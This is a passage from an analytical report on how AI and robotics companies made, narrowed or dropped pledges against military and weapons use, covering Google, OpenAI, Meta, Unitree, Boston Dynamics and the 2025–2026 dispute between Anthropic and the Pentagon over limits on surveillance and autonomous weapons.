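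Some staff at DeepMind's London office now hope to regain influence through a union. Of the union members there who voted, 98% backed the attempt (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They want an independent ethics body, a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds, and the return of a pledge on weapons and surveillance that Google dropped in 2025. Google replied that its employees had held no vote to unionise, which is true of the full group of roughly 1,000 people the union would represent. One researcher there said employees have leverage when they can make controversial projects more trouble than they are worth. If that is right, employees now have to cause much more trouble than in 2018, because Google has to weigh it against the government's possible retaliation as well as the value of the contract.

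Workers' groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also asked their companies to reject the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. A customer can protect itself against such pressure in its contract. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* reports that Israel's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids them to halt services because of a boycott.

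### Consumers and reputation

The public reacted within hours after OpenAI announced its classified-network deal. On 28 February 2026, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to an analysis by the app-data firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). One-star reviews rose nearly ninefold. Claude topped Apple's American app chart the same day, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

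The same data give reasons for caution. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, and its daily American users had fallen only 2% from the week before. Claude had also been rising quickly before the dispute peaked. It ranked 124th on 28 January and made only about 20 places of its climb in the last week, although those must have been the hardest to gain. Some people had other reasons to leave ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) mentions a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Trump. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* adds that the product was already losing ground to competitors.

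QuitGPT, a group promoting the boycott, claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this total includes people who had only pledged to leave or shared a post. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

Still, OpenAI responded to the public pressure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". The pressure led to new wording on surveillance, but the agreement remained in place. Google attracted much less attention when it signed two months later, even though the legal experts Nolan consulted thought its terms were weaker. Perhaps the first company to accept takes most of the blame, and later ones benefit because the public has grown tired of the issue.

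Refusing also suited Anthropic's business. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, had earlier argued that the company's reputation for caution was helping it win large corporate customers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the rise in app downloads as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be aligned. A few days of downloads can't establish that, and Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, which choose models largely on quality and price. Public investors may also be less patient. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could see the company as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

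### If one company refuses, will another accept?

A company may reason that refusing would achieve nothing because a competitor would take the contract. The strength of this argument depends on how many suppliers there are and how they make their decisions.

Suppose each supplier independently refuses with probability 0.8. The probability that all *n* suppliers refuse is 0.8ⁿ, so the buyer finds at least one willing supplier with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

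| Number of suppliers | Chance that the buyer finds a willing one | Chance that all of a given company's competitors refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% (it has none) |
| 4 | 59% | 51% |
| 8 | 83% | 21% |

With eight suppliers, the buyer will probably find one that accepts, even though each is quite likely to refuse. Each supplier would have to refuse about 97% of the time to bring the buyer's chances back down to 20%. The last column shows how often one company's refusal decides the outcome. With four suppliers it does about half the time, so "someone else would do it" is a poor excuse, but with eight suppliers that claim is true in roughly four cases out of five.

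These numbers apply only if the suppliers are interchangeable, and they are not. The Pentagon's eight partners for classified networks include cloud providers and a chipmaker, so there are fewer competing frontier models than partners. Until early 2026, Claude was the only such model on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Valinsky, and a refusal by Anthropic meant the Pentagon had to wait. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, Fortune reports. Quality matters even when a replacement is available. The White House reopened talks with Anthropic in April, after the company unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws.

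Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further reduce a developer's leverage because their makers cannot withdraw them. The Pentagon has made American open-weight models a priority. Even if every closed-model developer refused its terms, the armed forces could still use a model, though a somewhat worse one. That difference matters more for some tasks than others, since a model that is adequate for summarising reports may be useless for planning a cyber operation.

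Companies also do not decide independently. If they all always made the same choice, the buyer's chance of success would stay at 20% however many there were. If they followed a common decision half the time and each decided alone the other half, a buyer facing eight suppliers would succeed in about 52% of cases, compared with 83% if they always decided independently. The cross-company letter is based on this idea. Reece (2026) quotes its claim that the Pentagon was dividing the companies with "fear that the other will give in", a tactic that would work only if none of them knew where the others stood.

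The Decoder argues that OpenAI and Google should have set the same limits as Anthropic, which would have left the Pentagon with far fewer options. Altman says he asked the Pentagon to offer every company the terms OpenAI received, but that would make it easier for every company to accept. A formal pact to refuse would carry legal risk. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that lawyers had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the government paid them more. A joint refusal over surveillance might fare better than one over pay, but company lawyers would probably advise against trying it.

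Punishing one company for refusing can make the others less likely to refuse, because they can see what happened to it. If the fear of being blacklisted lowered each company's chance of refusing from 0.8 to 0.5, a buyer with four possible suppliers would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that accepted. The buyer can also strengthen its position by signing up more suppliers. Emil Michael told CNBC that when one partner did not want to work on the Pentagon's terms, officials "made sure that we had multiple different providers", Newsmax reports. He presented this as prudence, and relying on a single supplier would have been risky even if Anthropic had accepted all the Pentagon's terms.

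In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety effort wins, and the less safety effort it chose, the more likely a disaster is. They found that additional teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when reducing safety effort helps a team more than skill does. A team with a large lead can be more cautious and still win, which fits the leverage Anthropic had while Claude was alone on the classified network.

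In other ways the model fits military sales poorly. It assumes a single race with one winner, while the Pentagon buys from several companies at once, so a developer that arrives late can still get a contract. It better describes the pressure to train the next AI model quickly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This is compatible with the letter, whose signatories wanted companies to know more about each other's intentions. A company has more reason to hurry when it learns that a competitor is close behind, but less when it learns that the competitor will also refuse the military's terms.

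### Why are promises hard to keep when circumstances change?

A company often makes a promise when keeping it requires no sacrifice. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper about economic policy. One of their examples is a government that wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams and levees there. People build houses anyway, because they expect the government to protect them once the houses exist. Refusing to build dams and levees was the best policy when the government announced it, but it no longer is once the houses are there.

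A pledge to avoid weapons work can be reversed in the same way. While no army wants the model, the pledge helps a company recruit idealistic researchers. By the time an army does want it, the researchers have already joined, and the company may do better by dropping the pledge. Kydland and Prescott assume that whoever made the promise can change it later, which is true of usage policies. They also assume that everybody expects the reversal, which seems less true here, given how betrayed some of Google's employees felt.

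Their remedy is to replace discretion with rules that are difficult to change. Thomas Schelling had made a related point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a negotiator who visibly cannot give way may get a better deal, because the other side has to concede or go without. Amodei's public refusal worked somewhat like this, since backing down afterwards would have embarrassed Anthropic before its staff and customers. The tactic depends on the other side still being able to concede. Hegseth had already ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so he too would have had to back down in public. Schelling warned that talks can break down when both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands, and that is roughly what happened.

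Reputation can make a company keep its word without any binding rule. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed that a seller will keep its promises if breaking them would cost it more in future sales than it would gain immediately. Even at its full ceiling, Anthropic's contract is worth only about 0.15% of the company's current revenue. If giving way drove off customers worth more than that, refusing would be more profitable, as long as the government did nothing worse than cancel the contract. The threat of blacklisting could reverse that result.

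Klein and Leffler also assume that customers find out when a seller cheats, which is much less likely when the contract is classified.

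## What became of the earlier promises to stay out of weapons work?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each dropped or relaxed a published ban on military uses of their AI. The wording of two joint pledges, one against autonomous weapons and one against arming robots, has not changed. But soldiers in China and the United States have since fired weapons from robots that a signatory made.

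### Google

In 2018, Google's staff opposed a drone-footage contract that was part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started partly because its analysts had far more surveillance video than they could watch (ITPro, *Google publishes ethical code for AI following Project Maven fallout*, 2018). Days after confirming that it would not renew the contract, Google published a set of AI Principles (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

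The principles listed four kinds of AI application that Google would not pursue. The first was anything likely to cause overall harm. The second was weapons, along with any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". The third was surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and the fourth was technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. Google added that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

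Journalists noticed the loose wording at once. Kelleher's 2018 article was titled *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. It isn't clear that the principles ruled out Project Maven. Labeling objects in a video does not itself injure anyone, and many governments regard aerial surveillance of a battlefield as normal. But if the Pentagon used the labels to choose targets, the software might "directly facilitate injury". Whether the principles ruled out the work therefore depended on how the Pentagon used the labels, which Google was in a poor position to know.

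In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which had a ceiling of $9 billion. Google could argue that renting out computers is not weapons work, even if the customer uses them for warfighting.

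The four bans were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed them on 4 February, as Tiku and De Vynck reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google explained itself the same day in *Responsible AI*, a blog post that does not mention weapons. In it, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and another executive argued that AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They also said that democracies should win the global competition for AI leadership, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

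The list's replacement is much more flexible. Google says its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it will weigh whether the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. These general standards keep parts of the first and fourth bans, but the specific bans on weapons and surveillance are gone, and international law permits most weapons.

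Google kept its promise to stay out of weapons work at a cost in 2018, but withdrew it in 2025. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, called this a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google could reply that it had always reserved the right to change its mind. Its 2018 announcement mentioned a willingness to adapt, and by April 2024 it had a sentence beside the list of principles saying that the list "may evolve". But employees who stayed at Google because of the principles would hardly have expected "evolve" to mean that the ban on weapons could disappear.

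### OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day OpenAI published a rewritten policy that omitted "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which became widely known two days later through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

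OpenAI first explained that it wanted a clearer, more readable document with universal principles that people could easily remember. Its spokesperson would not say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. The spokesperson later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Verdict, OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed that work.

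The second explanation is more believable than the first. The ban on "military and warfare" uses was already clear, but it covered things OpenAI wanted to do. There was a reasonable case for narrowing it, since few people who object to AI weapons also object to fixing security flaws in open-source software. OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but it deleted the whole ban.

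Two critics saw early what the change would permit. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law, although much warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in a narrow sense. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. That work fits a ban on developing or using weapons only if counter-drone systems do not count as weapons.

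OpenAI withdrew its ban on military use but kept a ban on weapons, which it could largely interpret for itself. The old ban was little tested before OpenAI removed it. In 2023, the company declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce that ban against the Pentagon.

### Meta

Meta lets people download its open-weight Llama models for free if they follow an acceptable use policy. Mobile World Live reports that the policy prohibited uses connected with the military, warfare, nuclear industries and espionage.

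On 4 November 2024 Meta approved Llama for American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, but left its general ban in place (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors*, 2024). Meta also extended the exception to government agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

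On the day of the announcement, Lockheed Martin (2024) said its engineers had already built Llama into a tool for processing large quantities of data. Scale AI was adapting Llama for uses closer to the battlefield, including planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities (Clegg, 2024). In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that China and other competitors were racing to develop their own open models. He thought one open standard would probably come to dominate the world, and he wanted it to be American. He also wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for using it ethically and lawfully, which left Meta with little responsibility for policing that use.

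Three days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had built a tool called ChatBIT on an older Llama model, for possible military use. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop the researchers because they already had the model. Before the exception, the ban may therefore have restrained law-abiding American contractors more than the Chinese military, which gave Meta a decent argument for relaxing it.

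Meyer (2024) suggests another motive. American politicians were debating whether openly available AI helped China too much, and Meta did not want export restrictions on its models. A developer whose models help American soldiers has a better case against such restrictions. Both motives could be real, and either would explain the announcement.

Meta narrowed its promise by exempting five countries' governments from its ban on military use. The ban still formally applied to the Chinese armed forces, but the use it was meant to prevent went ahead anyway.

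### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in July 2018, six weeks after Google released its principles. Signatories agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine", according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, and promised not to take part in or support the development, trade or use of such weapons. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed as individuals. So did Elon Musk, who later founded xAI. Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* also lists Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research.

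The pledge covered less than many readers probably assumed. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) defined lethal autonomous weapons as ones that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could therefore help an army find targets without breaking the pledge, provided that a person approved each strike.

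Google and xAI have since agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Whether that counts as "support" for autonomous weapons depends on what the Pentagon does with the models, and the 2018 pledge gave nobody the job of finding out. No public evidence shows that either company has built a weapon the pledge forbids. Dean has acted most visibly in the spirit of the pledge, by joining the court brief in support of Anthropic in 2026. Hassabis put his name to the post that accompanied the end of Google's own weapons ban. He did not breach the pledge by doing so and could still keep it himself, but the end of the ban removed a company rule that had helped him keep it.

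The pledge is best described as kept but untested, though there is some doubt about the last year. Its organisers now expect less from companies. In 2018 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, praised AI leaders for "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect". In February 2026 he said that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act.

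### The 2022 letter on armed robots

Six robot makers published an open letter in October 2022: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They were worried about private individuals fixing guns to robots they had bought, Boston Dynamics' chief executive told Axios in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). In the full text, reproduced in I-Connect007's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), the companies promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they had no objection to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

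In August 2022, Russian media showed one of Unitree's Go1 robot dogs with a rocket launcher on its back. Unitree said that its products were for civilian use only and that it could not trace the robot, and it blamed resellers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*.

US Marines were the first armed force known to have fired a weapon from a Unitree robot after the letter. On 9 September 2023, they test-fired an anti-tank rocket launcher in California from what they called a "robotic goat" (Bray, 2023, *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center*). Air Force Times (2023) reported that the robot appeared to be a Go1. That same month, the US Army obtained a waiver to buy two of the newer Go2 model because it could not find enough satisfactory American robots, according to procurement records found by Martina,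 a Reuters reporter. He could not establish whether the Army completed the purchase.

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed Unitree's larger B1 model carrying a rifle in a joint exercise with Cambodia. A Chinese military video from April 2025 shows a Go2 hitting a target with a rifle, according to Kharon, a firm that researches companies' links to sanctions and security risks. However, DW found that a popular clip of armed Unitree humanoids was AI-generated.

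Unitree says it has always been a civilian company and that third parties made all the military modifications. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, largely believes this. He argues that the Chinese state never had to order Unitree to work with the army because it offered tax relief, cheap finance and official status, and encouraged universities, which are among Unitree's main customers, to do defence research. A company that simply responds to these incentives ends up supplying the military indirectly. YingYu Lin, a specialist on the Chinese military, is more suspicious, and told Kharon that the April 2025 video suggested a "mutual understanding" between the army and the company. Outsiders may never settle this, because Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 restrict what companies can disclose about the armed forces.

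It is hard to blame the customers alone. In December 2022, two months after the letter, North University of China stated in documents that its Unitree robots were for "weapon science and technology". Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. If Unitree was carefully reviewing its customers' intentions, it should have stopped before selling to a buyer known for weapons research, even if it never saw the university's documents.

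Unitree's customers armed the robots, but the pledge still failed. Unitree's own engineers seem to have kept the promise not to weaponise them, but either the company broke its promise to review customers or such reviews were not "possible". If Unitree developed any technical safeguard, it did not prevent the uses in these videos. The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, which limits the US military's future use of its robots. Indian Defense News' *US Labels BYD, Baidu, Alibaba as Enablers of China’s Military Ambitions* (2026) notes that a draft of the list appeared in February and was withdrawn.

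Boston Dynamics has done better at keeping its promise. In 2026 it abandoned a sale of its robot dog, Spot, to a supplier of police equipment after employees objected that the robots might carry flash-bang grenades, Semafor reports. The company said the deal risked undermining its anti-weaponisation pledge. It read the pledge broadly, since flash-bangs are meant to stun rather than kill, and gave up revenue. It also forbids weaponisation in its terms of sale, as it told WHDH (2026) when the US immigration agency bought its robots.

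Boston Dynamics may care more about the pledge than Unitree does, but it can also keep it more easily. Kharon puts the price of Boston Dynamics' Spot at $75,000 and that of Unitree's cheaper models at less than $3,000. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, some of them through resellers and online shops. Investigating every buyer is feasible for an expensive machine but probably not for a cheap one, and it is even harder for the makers of open-weight models.

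### Did procurement cause the changes?

Google, OpenAI and Meta could each change their rules without anyone else's approval, and none gave the public a chance to object beforehand. In all three cases, some military work came before the change and more came after.

| Promise | Notice of the change | Military work before | Military work after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on weapons and some surveillance | Blog post the same day, with no mention of weapons | Pentagon cloud contract, 2022 | Pentagon AI agreement, July 2025 | Kept at a cost, then withdrawn |
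| OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" | None; reporters noticed | Cybersecurity project with DARPA | Anduril partnership, 2024; Pentagon AI agreement, June 2025 | Withdrawn |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Public announcement the same day | Contractors already building with Llama | Headset partnership with Anduril, 2025 | Narrowed for five countries |
| 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons | No change | Not applicable | Classified-network agreements, 2026 | Kept untested, as far as anyone can tell |
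| 2022 letter on armed robots | No change | Not applicable | Armed Unitree robots in Chinese and American tests | Boston Dynamics: kept at a cost. Unitree: formally kept while the forbidden use went ahead |

This order of events is consistent with companies relaxing their rules to fit work they have already begun and want to expand. It does not show that the Pentagon demanded the changes. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" language into contracts came in January 2026, almost a year after the last change, and no earlier public document shows an official making a contract conditional on a new policy. The evidence that procurement caused a change is strongest for OpenAI, because the company itself named a Pentagon project that its old wording might have prohibited. The evidence is weaker for Meta, which gave its models away, though its contractors had customers to satisfy.

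Another possible explanation is that the companies came to see the world differently. Clegg's post names China, and Google's refers to a "global competition" in a "complex geopolitical landscape". Neither mentions Ukraine, but Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 gave people in Western technology companies an obvious example of a democracy that needed weapons, many of them cheap drones, and may well have made military work more acceptable to them. The rivalry with China was not new, since Beijing had published its national AI plan a year before Google ruled out weapons. But by 2025 the rivalry had intensified and AI had become more useful to armies.

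Better safeguards are a weaker explanation for these policy changes. Google published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for managing dangerous capabilities, alongside the revised principles, and said that experience had deepened its understanding of the risks. But if improved safeguards had been the main reason, Google would probably have said which of them made weapons work acceptable. Safeguards can't explain Meta's decision, because Llama is open-weight.

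Competition for ordinary customers probably mattered more. Amazon and Microsoft, which have larger cloud businesses than Google, had never ruled out weapons work, so Google's principles put it at a disadvantage in selling to governments and their suppliers. OpenAI also had reason to want a simpler policy in January 2024, when it was letting users build their own versions of ChatGPT. Meta wanted its models to become the standard that others built on. These commercial motives are hard to separate from procurement because the same contractors buy AI for office work and for weapons programmes.

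American politics may have affected the timing. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google acted weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. But OpenAI and Meta had made their changes under President Biden, and Meta announced its exception the day before the 2024 election. A friendlier White House may have made Google's decision easier without being the reason for it.

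Before Hegseth asked suppliers to accept any lawful use, Google had already replaced its ban on weapons with a promise to respect international law and weigh the benefits against the risks. It had much less left to give up than a company whose contract still prohibited specific military uses.

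## What happened when Anthropic kept two limits on military use?

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, and in February 2026 the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. This is the best-documented test of a restraint commitment, because Anthropic's lawsuits made the two sides' emails, memos and sworn statements public.

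### How Claude got into classified work

Anthropic says it has supported American troops since June 2024. The armed forces used Claude through other companies' platforms, including Palantir's. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses.

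Anthropic's terms for military use of Claude included the two limits from the start. The limits were in force when a Pentagon security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and when the CDAO signed its $200 million agreement in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk in Anthropic before March 2026.

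Military users worked under a government addendum to Anthropic's usage policy that was looser than the rules for businesses. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit, says the Pentagon did not object to what the addendum still prohibited, built the models into its operations, and expanded their use. This is one party's account, but it is consistent with the clearance and the contract.

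### The two limits

The Pentagon changed its position in September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. It now wanted Anthropic to remove all restrictions and to let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on keeping two prohibitions:

- Mass domestic surveillance, meaning the use of AI to monitor Americans on a large scale. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, which this limit does not cover.
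- Fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defines as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The limit does not cover partially autonomous weapons, such as those that Ukraine uses.

Amodei does not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier models are too unreliable to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. His reasoning implies that the limit should eventually lapse, but he named no test a model would have to pass. Anthropic itself would therefore decide when to lift the limit, and by then it might have commercial reasons to decide quickly.

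Amodei objects more fundamentally to mass surveillance, which he calls incompatible with democratic values and says is legal only where the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine millions of these records, which may each reveal little, into a picture of anyone's life. In his emails to the Pentagon, he also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

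Both limits were only contract terms, since Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude. The company refused to give up the right to call certain uses a breach of contract. Such a clause would give the Pentagon's own lawyers a reason to say no, though it would not stop a determined official.

### From emails to an ultimatum

Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, politely exchanged emails and draft contract language. In January Amodei wrote of his "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise and said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The emails became public in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) concludes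 from them that the two men's underlying dispute was about who decides how the military uses frontier AI.

Meanwhile, a military operation had made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. On 3 January, American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a mission that included bombing several sites in Caracas. They used Claude through Palantir, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, though it is not clear what for. An Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether the company's technology had been used, and the question alarmed the Pentagon, Scientific American reports. A senior official told Axios that the question suggested Anthropic "might not approve if it was".

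Anthropic denied that it meant to signal disapproval. In what appears to be the same incident, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The episode matters for other developers too, because officials treated the question as a sign of disloyalty, and asking is one of the few ways a company that sells through an integrator can learn about such uses.

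Both sides also argued in public. Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In an essay published that month, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Pirate Wires reports that Michael believes Anthropic leaked the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who oppose Trump.

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who attended and whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively,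 the Pentagon might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. They make more sense as two ways to punish a refusal. On 26 February he announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon called him a liar with a "God complex".

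At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and others that depended on it had six months to stop. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks.

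Civilian agencies obeyed at once. The health department said it would disable Claude, the Treasury stopped using it, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The formal letters, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic a day later. They invoked two supply chain laws and were much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered the use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. An aircraft maker could therefore still use Claude for payroll.

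But the talks had not ended. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) confirmed the next day that the two were negotiating again. It is not clear why the talks failed. It cannot have helped that on 4 March a news site published an internal message from the night of the ban, in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He apologised for the message's tone.

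The California court thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic. If so, the limits may have been less of an obstacle than the public argument about them.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument behind this is that voters can remove a president who wages war badly but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says it cannot expect to embed its product in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

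In a four-page memo that the Pentagon used to justify the designation, Michael made the practical argument that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government has since dropped its claim that the company could access a model after delivering it.

Michael's complaint about an "approval role" is harder to dismiss. He says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in operational decisions, and the California court found no evidence that it sought any control beyond its usage policy. Both sides may be describing the same offer. A company lawyer would see an exception as a way to make a ban more flexible, while an officer in the middle of an operation would see it as having to phone a supplier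 for permission.

The Pentagon also argued that the limits were unnecessary because mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and its own policies restrict fully autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael told the network.

This does not fully answer Amodei, because his main example of surveillance, the bulk purchase of personal records, is legal. The Pentagon's own policy on weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change it. If the Pentagon did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, the limits would have restricted it little.

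The precedent is a better reason to reject the limits. If several suppliers each set their own, soldiers would have to remember which model they could use for which task. A supplier could also add another limit at the next negotiation, perhaps after the armed forces depended on its product.

### What the limits left open

Hours after Trump's order, the United States attacked Iran. Central Command, the headquarters in charge, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Several days later, two sources told CBS News that the military was still using Claude.

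Claude did much of this work inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). That was ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Decoder reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It is hard to tell how much of this Claude did, because Maven also relies on other software and most of the accounts come from anonymous sources.

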